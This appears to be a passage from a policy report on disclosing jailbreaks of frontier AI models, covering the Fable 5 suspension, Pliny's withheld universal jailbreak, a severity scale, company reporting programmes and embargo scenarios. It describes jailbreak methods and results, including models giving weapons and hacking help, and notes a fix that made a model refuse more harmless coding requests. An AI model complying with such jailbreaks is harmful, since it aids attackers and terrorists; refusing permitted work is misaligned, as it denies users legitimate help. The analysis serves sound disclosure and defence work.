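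Moussouris wrote that this was "not a guardrail bypass". Defenders routinely find flaws, fix them and test the fixes, and she thought nobody could remove that ability from the model without making it worse at defence. She was tempted to print the researchers' request on a T-shirt with "this shirt is a munition" on the back, like the T-shirts of the 1990s, when the US government classed strong encryption as a munition.

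A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, and an attacker can use the same knowledge. A script that tests a repair may also show how to attack a machine that hasn't been repaired. Anthropic later acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, so the officials had some reason to think the safeguards had let through something they were supposed to stop.

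The evidence favours Moussouris on whether this gave attackers anything new. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration, even the much older Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from that result, but it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, and it named the models.

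Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised an open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported more than 40 signatories by the evening of Sunday 14 June, including Moussouris and the computer scientist Paul Vixie. In the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, the signatories accepted that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but not that they were uniquely good. They argued that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind, so the order deprived defenders of a tool without limiting attackers much. They also objected to the government's use of a piece of research, arguing that security work never makes a system fully safe and that people publish or report flaws so that companies can keep improving, "not to ban the technology".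 Not all of them wanted AI regulation, but they wanted any rules to rest on scientific evaluation and give companies time to fix problems.

Moussouris said that her colleagues had signed without seeing Amazon's paper, and she believed that she was the only outside expert who had read it. Most of the signatories were therefore relying on other people's accounts when they described the finding, though their general point about defenders doesn't depend on the paper.

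An administration official told Axios that the administration had singled out Anthropic because no other company's model surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. That would be a good reason to worry about a jailbreak that unlocked Mythos's full abilities. Stamos said that Amazon's jailbreak did not do this, because Fable 5 could show that a flaw was exploitable but, unlike the Mythos models, could not assemble a complete attack on its own. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood "on very shaky legal ground", since Congress had not designed the powers behind it for publicly accessible AI systems.

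### The model's return

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had ended without agreement. Officials reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many specialists consider impossible for any current model.

Anthropic eventually offered a more modest measure, a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July. Anthropic also opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and proposed a shared scale for rating their severity.

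Moussouris had predicted that any attempted fix would make the model worse for defenders, and Anthropic conceded that the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. She complained in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that most organisations would never qualify for Mythos and would have to put up with the interruptions. She also expected other American companies to make their models over-cautious to avoid similar treatment.

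By early August, Fable 5 had been shut down only once, although some social-media users have claimed that Pliny caused a second shutdown in July. The notices that Anthropic had added to its launch announcement by then listed one suspension and one return. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, noted on 18 July that the company was about to include the model in two of its subscription plans, so Anthropic was widening access that month.

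### The post of 24 July

On 24 July Pliny announced a universal jailbreak that they said worked on all models. Pliny had usually told the company and the public at the same moment, but this time did not publish the method and said they would hold it back for "a responsible disclosure period".

Pliny withheld the jailbreak because they feared that publishing it would lead to more bans on models, and because they wanted time to brief experts and policymakers. They rejected the usual reason for an embargo, that publication would make the world more dangerous, which fits their older view that guardrails achieve little. Pliny was trying to protect the public's access to AI models from governments, rather than protecting users from attackers as an ordinary embargo does.

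After June the fear of bans was reasonable, although events earlier in July had suggested that they were less likely. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had gone on general release once the US government lifted its restrictions on access, and AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking within hours, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). These jailbreaks were more serious than any reported in Fable 5. Yet Sol was apparently still available on 18 July, when Willison described it as the competitor that had forced Anthropic to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions.

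Briefing policymakers was also risky. Fable 5 went offline after a company privately told senior officials about a jailbreak, while no one has shown that Pliny's public post two days earlier had a comparable effect. A careful briefing might calm officials, particularly if it explained what other models can already do, but it might also alarm them, as Jassy's call did.

Coordinated disclosure, as CERT/CC practises it, ordinarily has a named recipient, a deadline and a fix. Pliny's phrase alone gives no end date for the period. The experts and policymakers Pliny wanted to brief can't repair a model unless they work for its developer, and Pliny had previously spoken in favour of removing refusals rather than strengthening them. Without a fix, the delay might give officials time to prepare, but the models would remain just as vulnerable to the method.

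In fairness to Pliny, nobody had set up a suitable way to report the jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, found that several large developers exclude jailbreaks from their flaw-reporting programmes. OpenAI and Anthropic do accept reports about chemical and biological weapons, but under NDAs that do not clearly let a finder warn other affected companies. Anthropic's new programme has no NDA, but it covers only Fable 5 and only hacking, while Pliny described a method for every model on the market.

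Some people praised Pliny's decision to withhold the jailbreak, and others called it cowardice. By Pliny's own reasoning the critics have a point, because if publication would do no harm, the threat of a ban kept people from reading something harmless. The decision is easier to defend on grounds that Pliny rejected. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that posting a powerful jailbreak openly is unsafe, since criminals or terrorists could use it before developers respond. If they are right, withholding it was sensible, though Pliny's reason for doing so had little to do with safety.

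Because the method was private, outsiders could not test whether the jailbreak worked on all models. Research by one of the pair gives the claim some support. It combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four frontier models it covered. But that is well short of all models, and Anthropic had disputed Pliny's last big announcement, saying that some of the outputs came from a different model.

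The last known status of the method dates from 24 July 2026, when Pliny was withholding it.

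## Private reporting or public release for frontier-model jailbreaks

Someone who finds a serious jailbreak in a frontier model (one of the most capable on the market) can publish it, report it privately, or report it first and publish later. Most software security researchers eventually settled on reporting flaws privately and setting a deadline after which they may publish. Jailbreakers have no such custom, partly because a prompt is easier to misuse than most software flaws and partly because many AI companies have no proper way to receive reports.

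### The case for publishing

Publishing a jailbreak lets people outside the company find out how well its safeguards work. Otherwise users and officials depend on the company's own account, and a company that advertises strong safeguards has a reason to play down a jailbreak.

Finders and developers can reveal that a jailbreak exists without publishing the prompt. According to *Policy Pulse*, OpenAI did this in July 2026, when it disclosed AISI's universal jailbreaks in the safety document for GPT-5.6 and acknowledged that some worked for long hacking tasks. *Jailbroken* (2023), a study of why safety training fails, left out the prompts for its strongest attacks, and the researchers sent preliminary results to OpenAI and Anthropic. Without the prompts, readers have to trust claims they can't test. An outside expert can check a private report, as Katie Moussouris did with Amazon's, but everyone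 else then has to trust the expert.

Publication is also supposed to make companies act, and private reports have had mixed results. In September 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper of the non-profit MATS Research was generating examples of misbehaving AI agents to train monitoring systems. Two or three hours of modification turned the prompt for this work into a universal jailbreak. *From safety research prompt to cross model universal* (Barton-Cooper, 2026) describes reporting it to every affected company that could be reached. Some companies fixed it, while others kept releasing new frontier models without a fix.

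Outside pressure seems to matter, though it does not have to come from a published prompt. Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave, who runs the AI testing group FAR.AI, note that Anthropic has an open reporting programme for hacking jailbreaks but a closed one for those involving biological and chemical weapons. They attribute the difference to the government's suspension of Fable 5, which gave Anthropic a strong reason to improve how it handles hacking reports.

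Keeping a jailbreak secret achieves less if attackers can find it themselves. Every technique in Barton-Cooper's prompt was already in the published literature, and Pliny independently found a similar jailbreak that worked on GPT-5.2. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* reports that eleven jailbreaks already in the firm's catalogue worked on Fable 5 within hours of its release. 0DIN sells security services and benefits from a high count, and the count does not show how dangerous the answers were. Still, skilled attackers probably don't need published prompts, though people who could not write their own do benefit from them.

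### The case for private reporting

To use a newly published software flaw, an attacker often has to write or adapt a program and find machines that still have the flaw. A universal jailbreak can be much simpler to use. Barton-Cooper's is a template into which anyone can insert a harmful question, so a stranger could copy it and use it within minutes.

A jailbreak may also harm people who have never used the model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons, design explosives and plan attacks. One of the best arguments for full disclosure in software is that a warning lets people protect themselves, for example by disconnecting a vulnerable server. That argument is weaker for jailbreaks, because a possible bombing victim can do nothing useful with the news that a chatbot has one.

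Private reporting has an advantage with AI that it lacks with most software, because a company that blocks a jailbreak on its own servers protects every conversation at once, without waiting for users to install anything. An embargo can therefore be short if the company acts quickly. If it ignores the report, secrecy mainly protects its reputation while the model stays vulnerable.

Pliny believes that guardrails achieve little. This is a fair objection to keeping a jailbreak secret if it produces only what a search engine would provide, but not if it gives expert help unavailable elsewhere. The choice between private reporting and public release should therefore depend on how serious the jailbreak is.

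### Measuring severity

When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for hacking-related jailbreaks, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners helped develop it. Its levels are 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

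Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack it works on. Ease of weaponization depends on the effort and skill needed to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack, and discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the jailbreak.

The total gives a provisional level, which assessors may raise but not lower. They might raise it if the company has no fix in prospect, or if the model has revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated level 0.

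Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a common piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, would have received a higher rating than the same jailbreak today. It now rates 0 because every security scanner detects the flaw, so an attacker gains nothing from the jailbreak.

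This is a sensible way to measure added danger. It partly supports Pliny, since a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new counts as harmless. It also suits Anthropic, which had spent June arguing that other models could match what Amazon had found in Fable 5.

A jailbreak that is already public gets the full score for discoverability, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get zero. Posting a prompt may therefore raise its severity rating, which is reasonable because more people can use it. But a company can also hold the rating down by keeping the finder quiet, so outsiders should know whether a low rating reflects a weak jailbreak or only a secret one.

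### Partial fixes and several companies

An embargo assumes that the company can fix the flaw before the embargo ends. Google doubts this for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote its reason for not running a disclosure programme for them, which is that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples.

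Barton-Cooper's tests give the reply some support. Barton-Cooper inserted 179 requests about weapons and hacking into the same jailbreak and tried them on 23 models from seven companies. The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a fully harmful answer every time, while three newer Claude models never did. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick complied with all but one request, but its newer Muse Spark 1.1 gave no clearly harmful answer. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro still complied with 34 per cent of the requests with its extended reasoning at the lowest setting. An automated judge scored the answers, and a model that resists one prompt may not resist another, but the results show that companies can do far better than some have.

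Google is probably right that nobody can soon make a model immune to jailbreaks in general, but an embargo only needs to give a company enough time to block the reported method and its close variants. Anthropic did this within three weeks for Amazon's technique, though the fix also led to more refusals of harmless requests. A fixed deadline suits such repairs better than a promise to wait for a complete fix, which a company might never finish.

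Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let finders describe their work in general terms after the deadline, but NDAs would still cover full prompts and harmful outputs. This is stricter than software practice, where researchers often publish enough for others to reproduce the flaw. The restriction makes sense if old prompts can still work on other models, but it makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a fix works.

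A jailbreak that works on several companies' models is harder to handle, because the companies may act at different speeds or disagree about whether they have a problem. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) tried to manage such a case. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) covers one jailbreak affecting eight AI services and another affecting seven. CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, and published on 25 April. The first five companies had 50 days before publication, and X had 17. Microsoft's Copilot was among the affected services, but Microsoft is not on the list of companies notified.

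CERT/CC wrote that various companies had sent statements and changed their services, but its notice includes only one statement, from DeepSeek, which called the problem "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not an architectural flaw. The notice lists the status of the other six companies as unknown. The embargo gave them time to act, but readers could not tell which of them had done so.

Researchers and companies also disagree over more ordinary flaws in AI products. In July 2026 the security firm Wiz disclosed GhostApproval, a flaw in six AI coding assistants that could trick a user into approving changes outside the project folder. *Policy Pulse* reported that Amazon, Cursor and Google had fixed it and that two other companies were still working on it. Anthropic disputed that GhostApproval was a vulnerability, though it had added relevant warnings to its product nine days before Wiz's report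 arrived.

### Where a finder can report

In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. The terms they describe may have changed since.

Anthropic and OpenAI both run bounties for jailbreaks that get a model to help with biological, chemical and similar weapons. A researcher has to apply, be accepted and sign an NDA, and the company then grades the submission by criteria the researcher cannot see. Anthropic forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its consent. OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

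An NDA is legitimate here because a leaked answer about nerve agents could be dangerous long after the company has blocked the prompt. But that danger does not explain a permanent ban on saying that a jailbreak existed or how long the company took to fix it. Anthropic accepts time limits on secrecy when it finds flaws in other people's software. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* sets a target of sharing details after 30 days for the more serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or sooner if a patch comes out.

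Anthropic's programme for Fable 5 jailbreaks is much closer to that model. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, report it to other companies and publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. However, the programme pays nothing, even though Anthropic has warned that a finder without a well-paid legitimate channel may sell a jailbreak on the black market.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from whatever flaw-reporting programmes they have. Google directs people to its products' feedback tools, which let them give an answer a thumbs-down or submit a legal complaint. Neither has a suitable place to explain a method that works across thousands of questions. SpaceXAI gives an email address for safety problems. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to that address, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear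 instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

SpaceXAI may have acted despite its silence. Barton-Cooper later found its Grok models much more resistant to the jailbreak from September, though the company never confirmed a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some companies avoid answering because a written record of a known danger could help people sue them. That is plausible, but an overworked or badly organised safety team would also leave messages unanswered.

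In 2024, Anthropic offered an open email address for safety reports alongside a bug bounty that researchers had to apply to join, according to HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. It has also faced complaints. *Cross-Model Context Inheritance in Anthropic's Claude*, an unconfirmed account, describes 94 days without a substantive answer in 2026. The person who reported the problem says that Anthropic sent two template messages sixteen minutes apart on 27 February and then nothing.

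David Kuszmar reported Inception, one of the jailbreaks in CERT/CC's notice. Kuszmar's *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (2026) described flaws that worked on nearly all major language models. On 5 December 2026, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) relayed a complaint that appears to be Kuszmar's. According to the complaint, two of the researcher's seven jailbreaks had worked on Claude and Anthropic had marked them "resolved", but Inception still worked with the same prompts a few days before the company's stock-market flotation. The researcher also complained that Anthropic did not answer emails.

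Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly, and nobody else has confirmed the test. If the complaint is accurate, neither a private report nor CERT/CC's public notice more than a year earlier led to a lasting fix. The results might differ from Barton-Cooper's because the questions were different. The researcher's examples included petrol bombs and methamphetamine as well as uranium enrichment, and Anthropic's strongest filters focus on the most serious dangers.

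### Proposals for a better system

In March 2024 Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues proposed two kinds of safe harbour for people who test AI models in good faith. A company would promise not to sue them and not to close their accounts for breaking usage rules during the research. Without the second promise, a company could shut a researcher out of a hosted model. Safe harbours would make reporting less risky, but they would not require companies to read the reports they receive.

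A year later, Longpre and another group of colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, broader company programmes to receive the reports, and a shared centre to pass them to every affected developer.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's August 2026 plan is more specific to jailbreaks. They want companies to publish their grading criteria, keep reporting programmes open all year and allow researchers under NDA to report jailbreaks to governments and other affected developers. Later, an independent clearinghouse would check finders' identities, grade jailbreaks by a common standard and notify all affected companies and relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help finders publish accounts of their work, pay them from a fund supplied by the companies, and publish how long each model took to fix.

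Such a clearinghouse would be useful, but criminals and spies would badly want to steal its collection of working jailbreaks. It would also need to stay independent of the companies that funded it. Ilona Cohen, the chief legal and policy officer of the bounty platform HackerOne, warned that a US government clearinghouse for software flaws found with AI might become one that "functions like a committee", collecting information and then stalling when somebody had to act.

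Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that a team from six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI in July 2026. This open-source program sends reports of AI flaws straight into CERT/CC's coordination process, so someone who finds a flaw does not have to persuade each company separately to accept a report. But the tool is at an early stage, and companies can still ignore what CERT/CC sends them.

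### One jailbreak, five companies

Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that gets five companies' models to give serious help with biological weapons. Four of them run their models on their own servers. Two of those four can block the prompt in a week, one needs a month, and one needs two months. The fifth has released an open-weight model and cannot change the copies people have downloaded.

If the researcher posts the prompt immediately, the companies, governments and would-be attackers can all learn of it that day. Two companies block it within a week, but this protects the public less if attackers can switch to a model that is still vulnerable and about as capable. The slower companies may hurry once the prompt is circulating, but anyone can use it on their models until they block it. It will keep working on downloaded copies of the open-weight model.

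If the researcher reports the prompt through an NDA-bound bounty at one of the two fastest companies, that company learns of it on the first day and blocks it within a week. The other four may never learn of it, and officials and the public find out only if the company decides to tell them. One benefit is that attackers don't get the prompt from the researcher, but anyone who discovers it independently can use it on the other four models until somebody else reports it.

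Under a coordinated 45-day embargo, all five companies and a few officials learn of the prompt on the first day. Three companies block it by the deadline. The coordinator then announces which models are still vulnerable, without publishing the prompt. Customers of the slowest company can pressure it to act, but attackers also learn which model to try during the two weeks before the company fixes it. The open-weight copies stay vulnerable, and their developer can only warn people and build better safeguards into the next version.

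For a jailbreak this dangerous, the embargo is the best of the three, provided the companies respond and the officials do not shut down all five models on the first day. If the prompt produced only a petrol bomb recipe that anyone could find online, posting it immediately would add little danger, and 45 days of secrecy would be hard to justify.
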